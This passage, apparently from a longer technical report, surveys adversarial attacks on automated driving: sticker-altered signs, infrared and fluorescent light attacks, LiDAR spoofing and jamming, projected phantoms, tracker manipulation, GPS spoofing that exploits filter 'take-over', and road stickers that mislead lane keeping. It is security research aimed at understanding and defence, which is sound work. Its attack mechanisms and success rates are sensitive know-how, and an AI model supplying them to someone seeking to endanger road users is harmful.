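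Dede and colleagues rate the impact of their altered-sign scenario as medium to high, depending on which marking the attacker chooses. They give no single rating for ease of detection, because some alterations are obvious and others may go unnoticed until an accident. The attacker must first study the car's camera and classifier and physically test patterns.

During 18 months of research, the security company McAfee tested altered signs on real cars. Its team designed stickers that fooled its own webcam classifier, then tried them on a 35 mph sign in front of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. The cars' cameras, supplied by Mobileye, read the sign as 85 mph. The team removed the stickers one by one, and the error persisted even when only a strip of black tape remained, lengthening the middle bar of the 3.

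The misreading also affected the car's speed. On a car with an early version of Tesla's adaptive cruise control, the driver could set the speed to the detected limit by double-tapping a lever. When the driver did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. Level 2 systems like this one depend on the driver to intervene. McAfee's limited tests of a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera didn't reproduce the error, and the company described the work as "highly academic at this time". According to Fortune (2020), Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016.

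Digital Trends reported that Intel, which owned Mobileye, said the tape was not an adversarial attack because some human drivers might also have read the altered sign as 85. It still counts as one under the definition used here, since someone changed the input on purpose to make a model fail. But Intel's objection is partly right about the threat model, because anyone with tape can turn a 3 into something like an 8 without needing a gradient or a substitute model.

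McAfee also compared deliberate changes to signs with accidental damage. Its webcam classifier still identified signs correctly when the team blocked part of them or placed stickers at random, and failed only when the stickers had the right colour, size and position. This fits the arithmetic above, although it is one company's demonstration with its own classifier. The Mobileye camera was less robust, and a smear of mud on the same digit might also have made it misread the sign.

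### What happened with cars on sale

Most attack papers test models that researchers built or downloaded. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs. They rebuilt three published hiding attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed the patterns for each on two substitute models. With five recognition functions to attack, this made 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

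Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and the other two succeeded every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% when their patterns were transferred to unfamiliar models. Poor reproduction of the attacks probably doesn't explain the gap, because on the original papers' own models the rebuilt attacks scored 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, close to or above the 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% the papers reported.

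Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the same car, and no attack worked on its speed-limit function. The original papers reported transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1% for those two attacks, so they understated the danger to this car. The third attack, which had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, failed against all four cars here. An average across products would therefore be a poor guide to any particular car.

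Three runs per combination is a small sample, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues reply that each run contains many moments at which the car could detect the sign, and that no combination gave mixed results. They also estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems generous because it includes all the sales of five brands, one of which they didn't test, and they tested only one model from each of the others.

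They think memory explains part of the low success rate. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These systems store a sign's type and location and clear the record only after the car has passed that location. An ordinary object tracker would lose the sign after about three seconds.

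Memory makes hiding harder and creating easier. Suppose that a car has m chances to detect and store a sign on its approach, and that the attack works with probability p at each one. A hiding attack has to work every time, while an appearing attack has to work only once:

hiding succeeds with probability pᵐ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p at 0.5 and five chances, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and appearing about 97%. Wang and colleagues applied this kind of formula to measurements at distances of up to 30 metres, with an attacker who knew the model. The success rate of one hiding attack fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, and that of Eykholt and colleagues' attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. For an attack published in both hiding and appearing versions, the appearing version had a success rate of 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for the hiding version.

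The formula treats the chances as independent, but the same sticker in the same light will tend to keep working or keep failing, so the formula may make hiding look harder than it is. The road test doesn't support the explanation very well either. Two attacks worked on one of the cars with a memory, while the other car that recognised stop signs had no memory and resisted all six combinations. Some other difference between the two products must have mattered, but outsiders can't inspect the software to find out what it was.

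A more practical problem with counting any detection before the car reaches the sign as a failed attack is that the detection may come too late. The pattern from Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign almost completely between 20 and 30 metres and in about 65% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. On this measure the attack nearly always fails, because the car eventually detects the sign. But a car travelling at 50 km/h that first detects a stop sign at 10 metres has to brake at 9.6 m/s² to stop in time, about as hard as tyres allow on a dry road. If the pattern also works beyond 30 metres, the attack could cause harm by delaying detection.

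Whether a misclassification attack succeeds depends on how the software stores its readings of a sign, which Wang and colleagues left for later study. If the software keeps the first reading, the attacker has to fool the camera from far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the outcome for a speed limit sign depends on what the camera reads up close.

The memory is useful in ordinary driving because it keeps a stop sign in force when a lorry briefly blocks the view. Waymo's cars lacked this kind of lasting record for a police officer's hand signal. The memory also keeps a false sign in force after a single detection, whether the cause is an attacker's poster or an advertisement that the car mistook for a sign.

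Later work fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that people take for logos or street art but sign detectors label as stop signs or speed limits. The average success rate in physical tests was 83.3%, and it reached 97% on the commercial systems of two large car brands. In a test of a whole driving system, the pictures caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while older methods never did. The paper is a preprint, and two of its researchers also worked on the study of commercial cars, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

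Ma and colleagues also showed volunteers their pictures and those of an earlier method. Of the participants, 68% recognised the earlier method's pictures as traffic signs. Using pictures that people recognise as signs is close to putting up a counterfeit sign, which would also affect human drivers.

### Light instead of stickers

Stickers stay on the sign, where anyone can find them. Several groups have instead used light, which an attacker can switch off. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes four forms: an invisible infrared spot, a laser line, an artificial shadow and a projected image. Each attack has the same aim as in the equations above, but δ is now made of light or shadow. Projectors can also create phantom pedestrians and cars, which is a problem for object detection.

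Some attacks are invisible to people because they use near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Many digital image sensors detect this light and record it as red or purple. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) used it to make a classifier assign a sign to a wrong class they had chosen. They also built a detector for such attacks. Its F1-score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was up to 99%.

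In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) added remote control to sign attacks. They mounted a spinning infrared display on a sign and could switch on its pattern for a chosen vehicle. People could see the sign almost normally through the display. The paper reports high success rates in tests on 12 models at up to 20 metres. The method works only at dawn or at night, and only on cameras without an infrared filter. The paper therefore proposes fitting a filter as one defence, though this would be less attractive on cars that use infrared cameras to see better in the dark.

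Daylight weakens other light attacks too. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) tested nearly invisible fluorescent patches that glow under ultraviolet light. At night, attempts to hide a sign or get it misclassified both succeeded more than 80% of the time. Hiding signs worked poorly above 2,000 lux, less than a tenth of the sunlight in the car-park tests by Wang and colleagues, but creating a false sign worked even in clear daylight. These outdoor tests mainly measured the AI component, not a whole car's response. Guo, Wu and colleagues (*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024) exploited the rolling shutter, which makes a camera record an image row by row. Light that flickers too fast for the eye to see can then leave stripes in the picture.

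Glare from a low sun or oncoming headlights is the accidental counterpart of a light attack. It is common, doesn't target particular cars, and also disturbs human drivers, who tend to slow down. Darkness alone also makes signs harder to recognize. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) introduced more than 11,000 night-time images from India because existing daytime benchmarks don't capture such conditions. A model trained on few night scenes may fail at the hours when light attacks work best, with or without an attacker.

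An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera, and the closest accidental equivalent is a dirty lens. Unlike an altered sign, which affects every vulnerable car that passes, the sticker affects only one car but is present at every sign on its route.

### Taking the sign down

Removing a stop sign or covering it with a bag is a more dependable way to make cars miss it than any of these attacks. It works on every make of car, in any light, and requires no substitute model or test drives. The car's memory doesn't help because it never sees the sign, although a car whose map records the stop may still stop there. A hedge that grows over the sign has the same effect accidentally.

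Unlike removing a sign, adding an adversarial pattern can single out automated cars, or one make of them, while human drivers go on stopping as usual. The pattern may also last longer, because people are likely to notice a missing stop sign but few would report one with a little graffiti on it. Dede and colleagues estimate that a road authority could restore an altered sign within hours of someone detecting the change.

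## How can object detection and speed estimation be made to fail on purpose?

A stop sign does not move, so a map can include it and the car can keep it in memory until the car has passed the sign. Sensors have to locate pedestrians and other cars again many times a second, and the planner also needs the speed of each one. An attacker can therefore add a false object to the car's list, hide a real one, or change the speed recorded for a real one.

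### False laser light

A LiDAR sensor fires a short pulse of infrared light and times the echo. The distance to the object is

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between pulse and echo. The division by two is needed because the light travels out and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means that the object is 30 metres away, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves it by 1.5 metres. The sensor repeats this in thousands of directions, typically about ten times a second. The result is a set of points in space called a point cloud, which the detection software searches for cars and people.

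A plain lidar echo carries nothing that identifies its source. If an attacker's laser pulse reaches the receiver at the right moment, the sensor calculates a distance from it and records a point where there is no object.

Attackers can remove an object from a sensor's data in two ways. Most sensors report only the strongest echo in each direction, so a strong false pulse replaces the real one. If the false pulse implies a distance very close to the sensor, the software discards the point as unreliable, leaving no point in that direction. The cruder method is jamming, which floods the receiver with pulses so that the measured distances become random and the object's shape is lost.

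Ordinary conditions produce similar errors. Raindrops and exhaust fumes create points where there is no obstacle, much like injected points. A shop window can reflect the beam and make a second car appear behind the glass. Spray from a lorry can weaken the echoes so much that most of the points on the vehicle in front disappear.

Another car's LiDAR is the closest accidental equivalent of an attack, because its pulses are also outside light at a wavelength the sensor detects. Manufacturers have therefore built protection against such interference into newer sensors. Some vary the timing of their pulses at random. Others use pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepts only echoes with the same gap. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) points out that neither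 feature was designed for security, although both make attacks harder.

### From a fake car to a hidden pedestrian

The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) compares spoofing attacks by how many false points they can inject, how well they control the points' distance and shape, and whether they work on a moving vehicle. The early experiments did poorly on all three counts.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make a fake obstacle appear about five metres in front of a car. They attacked the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Injecting points in simple shapes, such as a wall, failed every time, probably because the laser covered only about 8 degrees of the sensor's view, too narrow for a car that close. They then used optimisation, as in the attacks on signs, to choose where to place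 the points, which required full knowledge of the model.

The attack succeeded about 75% of the time with 60 false points, although a real car can return as many as a thousand. It worked partly because Apollo flattened the point cloud into a two-dimensional grid, losing much of the height information, and then counted reflections from the road surface as part of the obstacle. In one case, this turned a fake obstacle made from 20 points into an object with 283 points.

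The 75% figure comes from adding false points to a 30-second recording of real traffic, not from attacking a moving car. In Apollo's simulator, the fake obstacle made a car travelling at 43 km/h stop within one second. That deceleration, about 12 m/s², is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. It was possible only because the simulator had no physics and the car did exactly what the software planned. A real car would have braked as hard as its tyres allowed, which could still cause a rear-end collision. In a second scenario, the fake obstacle kept a car waiting at a red light after the light turned green, because Apollo needed 15 metres of space to drive around an obstacle.

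*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) described an attack that, unlike earlier ones, works without knowledge of the detection model. The attack injects up to 200 points in the sparse pattern that a distant or half-hidden car returns. A detector must accept such patterns to find real cars like these, so this weakness is hard to remove through training.

An attacker can make a car stop by faking an obstacle, or make it hit somebody by hiding a real one. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that hides objects from LiDAR by replacing their echoes with false ones very close to the sensor. Against a car moving at 5 km/h, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. It also reduced the detection rate of three models that combine camera and LiDAR data by between 43% and 76%, so the camera only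 partly made up for the missing points. The attack didn't exploit any weakness in the detector's training, because the points were removed before the detector received the data.

These attacks relied on precise timing, and most targeted an older sensor that fires in a fixed pattern. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* tested nine LiDAR models and found that the assumptions behind earlier attacks did not hold for the eight newer ones. But jamming doesn't depend on precise timing, and the same study used it as a new way to remove objects.

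Sato and colleagues were the first to try this at ordinary road speeds. On a private road, they placed a laser system near a pedestrian who stood two metres from the driving lane. A car with a LiDAR on its roof approached at up to 60 km/h, and the system began to track and attack it from about 110 metres away. The table shows the results at 60 km/h for two recent sensors, one without pulse fingerprinting and one with it. The miss rates without an attack are 100% minus the detection rates they reported.

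| Distance from car to pedestrian | Attack success, no fingerprinting | Missed without attack, no fingerprinting | Attack success, fingerprinting | Missed without attack, fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

On the first sensor, the pedestrian stayed hidden almost all the way to 20 metres, which Sato and colleagues use as the braking distance from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

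Fingerprinting had nearly defeated the earlier jamming method, which succeeded only 2.1% of the time. Sato and colleagues got around it with a much denser flood of pulses, some of which matched the expected gap by chance. This clearly worked on the road when the pedestrian was more than 50 metres away. At 20 to 30 metres it succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time with no attack, so there is little evidence that the attack had any effect at that distance. A detector with that miss rate would be a poor one to rely on in any car.

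They also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, another open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there as long as the attack lasted.

This is a system-level effect, but the vehicle used an older sensor and a conventional detector that groups neighbouring points by distance, without AI. None of the tests combined high speed, a learned detector and a vehicle driving itself. Robotaxi companies may also have defences that outsiders don't know about, and Sato and colleagues warned several companies before publishing.

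Jamming should in principle be easier to notice than a carefully placed fake, because a randomised point cloud looks nothing like a street. Sato and colleagues say that detecting it "should not be hard", but the Autoware vehicle kept driving. If software treats a scrambled region as empty space, a loss of availability becomes an error of integrity, and the car continues as if the road were clear.

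*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, lists several conditions for a hidden object to lead to a collision, including that the false signal is continuous and that the software relies mainly on LiDAR when it combines sensor data. It also describes attacks that slow detection down so that the correct result arrives too late.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. The interference needs less careful aiming but has to come from close range. Against a car moving at less than 10 km/h, the hiding attack succeeded 83.5% of the time at distances of up to four metres.

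Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, showed that real echoes normally survive jamming, though they are weaker. For each direction, a sensor records how much light arrives over time, picks the strongest peak and usually discards the rest, so a jammed sensor usually discards the real echo. An attacker's beam reaches several receivers at once and leaves the same pattern in all of them, whereas real echoes differ with the objects they come from. A neural network trained on simulated attacks learned to recognise this pattern and remove it. It recovered 92% of hidden vehicles when the car was stationary but only 73% when it was driving, which is the case that matters most. The method also needs the data that sensors normally discard.

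### Patches and phantoms

The same kind of calculated pattern that fools sign classifiers can also fool camera detectors. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, each with a confidence score, and keeps those that score above a threshold. To hide a person, a pattern has to push every box around that person below the threshold, because a single box above it still counts as a detection. Creating a false object takes only one false box above the threshold.

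*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews several physical attacks. A printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from a YOLO-family detector. A pattern resembling a QR code hid pedestrians from infrared detectors over a range of viewing angles. Posters laid on the road and designed to look natural made camera systems detect objects that weren't there, and 3D-printed shapes made LiDAR detectors report vehicles.

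It would be odd for an attacker to wear a hiding patch, because the attacker would then be the person the car fails to detect. It makes more sense to put the patch on a parked car or an obstacle, or to give clothing with the pattern to someone who doesn't know what it does. Detection can also fail without an attacker when something looks unlike the training examples, such as a person in a bulky costume or carrying a mattress.

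Phantoms are images of objects, shown by a projector or an electronic display, that a car treats as real. The name comes from 2020 work by Ben Nassi and colleagues, who projected such images in front of cars with driver assistance. According to Gupta and Passerone, a phantom pedestrian or vehicle can make a car brake hard, and a phantom speed limit can make it drive too fast. A detector that has learned to recognise people by outline and texture has no basis for rejecting a life-size picture of one. A printed cyclist on the back of a van can cause the same error by accident, but unlike a projection, it remains for investigators to examine.

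Because a phantom has no depth, LiDAR detects the wall or road behind it but no person, and a car that compares camera and LiDAR data can notice the conflict. An attacker can try to avoid this conflict with the frustum attack, also reviewed by Gupta and Passerone, which places false LiDAR points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so an object at 20 metres fits nearly the same image as one at 30 metres in the same direction. Data from both sensors then indicate a car, but at the wrong distance.

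### From a wrong position to a wrong speed

A car has to know its own speed and the speed of everything around it, and it measures the two differently. For its own speed, it counts wheel rotations, uses satellite positioning, and tracks how fixed surroundings shift from one camera or LiDAR frame to the next. Each source can be wrong even without an attack. Wheels that spin on ice, for example, overstate the speed. An attack on the LiDAR can corrupt the frame-to-frame tracking, and *SoK* describes a chain in which the resulting error in estimated motion causes a planning error and the car leaves the road.

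The speed of others comes from radar or from changes in position. Radar uses the Doppler shift, the change in frequency when a wave reflects from something that is moving towards or away from the sensor:

Δf = 2 · v · f / c

Here v is the relative speed and f is the radar's frequency. For a typical car radar at 77 gigahertz, each metre per second shifts the echo by about 510 hertz. A false echo with a different shift therefore gives a wrong speed directly, with no need to move the object. A false echo can also have the wrong delay, which gives a wrong distance. These errors also happen by accident, when an echo bounces off a guardrail before returning or another car's radar interferes.

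Radar gives only relative speed, so the car adds its own speed to get the other vehicle's speed over the ground. If its own speed reads 1 m/s too high, a parked car appears to creep forward at 1 m/s. But the closing speed, which determines whether the two will collide, is still right.

There is less published evidence on attacks against radar than against the other sensors. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey with the same short title as the one above, collected 53 papers about attacking or defending the AI in driving systems. Of those on perception, 60% concerned cameras and 21.5% LiDAR, leaving less than a fifth for everything else. Radar may be harder to fool, or researchers may have tried less often. The survey covers papers only up to 2021.

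Cameras and LiDAR obtain speed by comparing positions, which makes them sensitive to small errors. A simple camera method estimates distance from the height of the bounding box:

distance = focal length × real height / height in the image

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall is 37.5 pixels high at 40 metres. If its bounding box shrinks by one pixel, the distance estimated from the box's height becomes 41.1 metres. A shadow under the bumper or an adversarial patch can shift the edge of the box by that much, so either can change the estimated distance by more than a metre while the detector still finds the car.

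Some systems use a neural network to estimate depth for each part of the image. To make such a system misjudge speed, an attacker needs a depth error that keeps changing. If every estimate is 3 metres too long, the distance is wrong but the speed is right, because the error cancels when the software subtracts one position from the next. If the error grows by 0.3 metres per frame at ten frames a second, the speed is wrong by 3 m/s.

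Suppose that a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind another that is doing 10 m/s, and that its sensors deliver a frame every 0.1 seconds. Between two frames the gap shrinks by 1 metre. If an error moves the car ahead 0.4 metres too far away in the second frame, the gap seems to shrink by only 0.6 metres:

speed error = 0.4 m / 0.1 s = 4 m/s

Software that relied on these two frames alone would put the car ahead at 14 m/s and the closing speed at 6 m/s instead of 10 m/s. At a gentle 2 m/s², the distance needed to lose the closing speed is:

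true: 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 m

calculated: 6² / (2 × 2) = 9 m

Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 10 m/s, and its planner intends to brake at 2 m/s² and keep a gap of 10 metres. It should start braking 35 metres behind the other car, but if it underestimated the closing speed by 40%, it would wait until 19 metres. Keeping the 10-metre gap would then require braking at 5.6 m/s², although 2.6 m/s² would still avoid a collision. If it overestimated the closing speed by 40%, it would calculate a braking distance of 49 metres instead of 25 and brake much too early. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so a 40% underestimate cuts the calculated distance by 64%.

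### Why one bad frame rarely matters

Real systems don't calculate speed from two frames, because ordinary measurement noise would make the result useless. A tracker predicts where each object should be in the next frame, compares the prediction with the measurement and corrects its estimate by only part of the difference. In a simple version, the update for speed is:

new speed = old speed + β × (measured position − predicted position) / time between frames

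The factor β sets how much weight a new measurement receives. With β at 0.1, the 0.4-metre error in the example changes the speed estimate by 0.4 m/s instead of 4 m/s, and the calculated braking distance is 23 metres instead of 25. When the next frame shows the car in its true position, the correction goes the other way and removes most of the error. However, a low β also makes the tracker slow to respond when the car ahead really brakes.

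To sustain the full 4 m/s error, an attacker would have to move the box another 0.4 metres in every frame. After two seconds, the box would be 8 metres from the real car and would probably conflict with the other sensors' readings.

Tracking also covers gaps in detection. Suppose a tracker drops an object only after ten missed frames in a row, which takes one second. If a detector misses a car in 10% of frames at random, the chance of ten consecutive misses is one in ten billion. An attack that works in 96% of frames causes ten misses in a row about two times in three, while one that works in half of them does so about once in a thousand attempts.

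As with the stickers on signs, the chances are not really independent. Persistent natural causes, such as dark clothes on an unlit road, get past the tracker for the same reason that persistent attacks do. Shen and colleagues give tracking as one reason an error in a single model often has no effect on the whole car. Another is that a miss may do no harm if the object is still far away. In a demonstration, they simulated attacks on stop signs under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that success against the detector often failed to predict what the car did.

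An attack on the tracker itself tries to exploit this stability. For a few frames, the attacker shifts an object's box slightly in one direction, by too little for the tracker to treat it as a new object. The tracker then assigns a false speed to the existing track. When the attack ends, the real box may be too far from the predicted position for the tracker to match them. In that case, the tracker keeps moving the old track forward at the false speed until it deletes the track.

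With a false sideways speed of 2 m/s and a one-second limit, a car's recorded position moves two metres sideways, which can take a vehicle out of the lane or put a parked one into it. A few altered frames can thus have a longer effect than the same number of missed detections. A comparable error can happen by chance if the tracker swaps the identities of two similar cars that cross paths. The Uber car in Tempe had the opposite problem, since it kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's past positions.

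A pattern that stays in view for longer can also get past the filtering. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation, with pedestrians trying to make a car stop for a sign that wasn't there. They wore T-shirts printed with a picture of a red camellia that had a calculated stop-sign pattern hidden in it. One shirt was too small to have much effect, so two people each wore part of the picture and lined up from the camera's viewpoint. In some runs the pair stood still, and in others they walked along the pavement at the car's speed, which kept the picture in view.

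In ten runs of each test, neither a single pedestrian, standing or walking, nor a pair standing still ever made the car stop. A pair who walked with the car brought it to a full stop in five of ten runs. Persistence seems to matter, since a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in thirty.

The evidence for the calculated pattern is much weaker. Two walkers wearing an ordinary picture of the flower stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and two in plain shirts stopped it once. A gap at least as large as that between five stops and one would occur about one time in seven even if the shirts made no difference. The altered flower had fooled the model used to design it 32.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the plain flower, but this advantage mostly disappeared on the car's own software. That software also reported stop signs at the junction when no pedestrians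 were present. It was the only one of 27 available driving programs that responded properly to stop signs, so it may not be typical.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that someone could unintentionally stop a car by wearing a camellia T-shirt. But in their tests one person alone never stopped the car, so an accidental stop would require two people in matching shirts to walk beside a slow car by chance.

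## How can localisation and path planning be misled?

A car can detect every object around it correctly and still leave the road if its estimate of its own position is wrong. Baidu's Apollo software uses perception only to detect obstacles, and keeps the car in its lane by comparing its estimated position with a map. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Drift with Devil* that, on a typical local road, a sideways error of 0.9 metres takes a car off the road surface and one of 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane.

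The car moves in the opposite direction to the error in its estimated position. If the estimate is a metre too far right, the control software steers left to return to the middle of the lane. The car ends up a metre too far left, while the estimate places it in the middle.

### Three sources for one position

Apollo receives a satellite position once a second. With corrections from ground stations, a good receiver is accurate to a few centimetres, but reflections and atmospheric delays degrade the signal. Five times a second, software also matches the latest LiDAR scan with a stored three-dimensional map, but this works less well in rain or fog, or where the street has changed since it was mapped. Inertial sensors send readings 200 times a second to fill the gaps between these updates, but their small errors add up, so the satellite positions and map matches have to keep correcting the result.

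The usual way to combine these sources is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the position and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Shen and colleagues found it in 14 of 18 recent papers on the subject from leading robotics conferences. In one dimension, with P as the variance of the estimate and R as the variance of a new reading, the update is:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

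K is the weight of the new reading. It is close to 0 when the estimate is much more certain than the reading, and close to 1 in the opposite case. The filter also ignores readings that are too far from its estimate. A common test rejects a reading if

(reading − old estimate)² / (P + R) > 3.84

which would discard about one honest reading in twenty.

Suppose that satellite readings have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the position estimate's own standard deviation is 2 centimetres, K is about 0.04 and the filter rejects anything more than 20 centimetres away. A single false reading can then shift the estimate by at most 0.8 centimetres. If the estimate's standard deviation is also 10 centimetres, K is 0.5, the limit is 28 centimetres, and a single false reading can shift the estimate by up to 14 centimetres. The attack is about 18 times as effective in the second case because the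 car's position estimate is less certain.

### How a false signal takes over

Civilian satellite signals carry no proof of where they come from, so a receiver can lock onto a stronger false signal and calculate whatever position the attacker chose. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that identified 9,883 such spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016.

A car that estimates its position from three sources is usually harder to fool. Shen and colleagues divided a four-minute recording of a real drive in California into ten-second windows and searched each window for the false satellite positions that would cause the largest error. In 76% of the windows, even the best attack could not cause the 0.9-metre error needed to make the car leave a local road. LiDAR matching corrected the estimate five times between false readings. If each correction removes 30% of the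 error, for example, only about 17% is left when the next false reading arrives.

In 14% of the windows, however, the error grew exponentially to more than two metres. The outlier test compares each reading with the car's own estimate, which may be wrong. Once the false signal had pulled that estimate far enough from the true position, the correct LiDAR positions failed the test and the filter discarded them. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. From then on, only the satellite signal corrected the estimate, and the error could grow to any size.

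Take-over happened mostly when the filter's estimate or the LiDAR matching was unusually uncertain. In an artificial recording with no sensor noise, the worst error was only 7.6 centimetres. Ordinary imperfections such as a poor map match therefore make take-over possible, and an attacker doesn't have to cause them.

Shen and colleagues then built an attack that waits for such a period and tested it on six recorded drives. When the attack could last up to two minutes, it produced an error large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every drive, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average.

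These figures assume the best settings for each drive, which a real attacker would know only in hindsight. With settings chosen on four of the drives and tested on a fifth, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. Sending random false positions almost never worked against Apollo's filter (3.7% and 0.2%), but it succeeded in 72.5% to 97.4% of attempts against two simpler filters that researchers designed for drones and other robots. Even without an attack, those filters were sometimes off by more than a metre, while Apollo's reported accuracy was about five centimetres. Accuracy in normal driving therefore gave some protection, though not against an attacker who waits for the right moment.

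The attack has not been shown on a real car, partly because the law restricts satellite spoofing. In a simulator, a car running a complete version of Apollo hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The attacker has to follow the victim closely while tracking its position very precisely, which Shen and colleagues assume another self-driving car could do. They had access to only one production-grade filter, Apollo's, so they could not tell whether cars from companies such as Waymo were vulnerable.

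Tall buildings reflect satellite signals, which causes positioning errors without any attacker, and these errors can coincide with a poor LiDAR match. The main difference in an attack is that the errors can keep pushing the position estimate in one direction. Reflections are less likely to do this because they usually change as the car moves.

Shen and colleagues suggest checking the estimated position against an independent source, such as a camera that detects lane lines. The camera would show the car crossing a line when its estimated position was in the middle of the lane. But detecting the conflict doesn't give the car its true position, and it may have to stop in a motorway lane because it can't find the shoulder. The check would replace a loss of integrity with a loss of availability, which is usually less harmful.

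### Lane lines

Many driver-assistance systems already use a camera to detect the painted lines and steer towards the middle of the lane, without a precise map. Dede and colleagues list adding paint to the road to misguide a car as a typical attack on its AI.

In the best-known test, in 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab in China placed a few small stickers on the road surface at a junction. A Tesla Model S that was steering itself mistook them for a lane line and moved into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that a driver can override the system at any time. That is true of a Level 2 system if the driver reacts quickly enough, but a Level 4 car has no driver to step in.

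In *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), members of the lab returned to the problem with university researchers. They traced it to an overly sensitive lane detector, which accepted faint marks that a human driver would ignore. High sensitivity is useful on worn roads, where the real lines are also faint. As with traffic signs, creating a false object can be easier than hiding a real one.

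Takami Sato's *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021) tested patches that look like dirt on the lane against a lane-centring system already in use by drivers. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of 80 scenarios and took less than a second on average, which is less time than a driver normally needs to react. This weakens Tesla's argument, although the scenarios came from recorded driving, not from cars driving over a patch.

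Real roads have plenty of accidental patches, such as strips of tar over old cracks that can resemble lane lines. Road crews also sometimes leave old markings visible next to new ones, so failures at road works can look much like lane-marking attacks. Unlike a satellite signal, a patch or sticker stays on the road, where investigators can photograph it.

### Harmless objects and cautious planners

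A planner can also make a bad decision when all its inputs are correct. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues looked for such decisions in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. They assumed an attacker who does not tamper with the car's sensors or computers and only places ordinary objects near the road, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, or drives another vehicle normally.

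A car should stop for a box in its lane, so Wan and colleagues had to define when a stop is unreasonable. They wrote rules for objects that should not affect the planner's decision, for example because they are off the road. Their program then moved such objects around in simulated scenes to find positions that changed the decision anyway. It found nine weaknesses. Seven could make a car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

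In Apollo's code, the safety margin around obstacles can make the car stop when it has room to pass. The planner starts with the width of the lane, subtracts 0.4 metres for each obstacle beside it, and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining space is narrower than the car. If a lane is 2.8 metres wide and a box stands just outside it on each side, the planner calculates 2.0 metres of free space. It therefore stops a car 2.1 metres wide, although the car could pass with about 35 centimetres to spare on each side.

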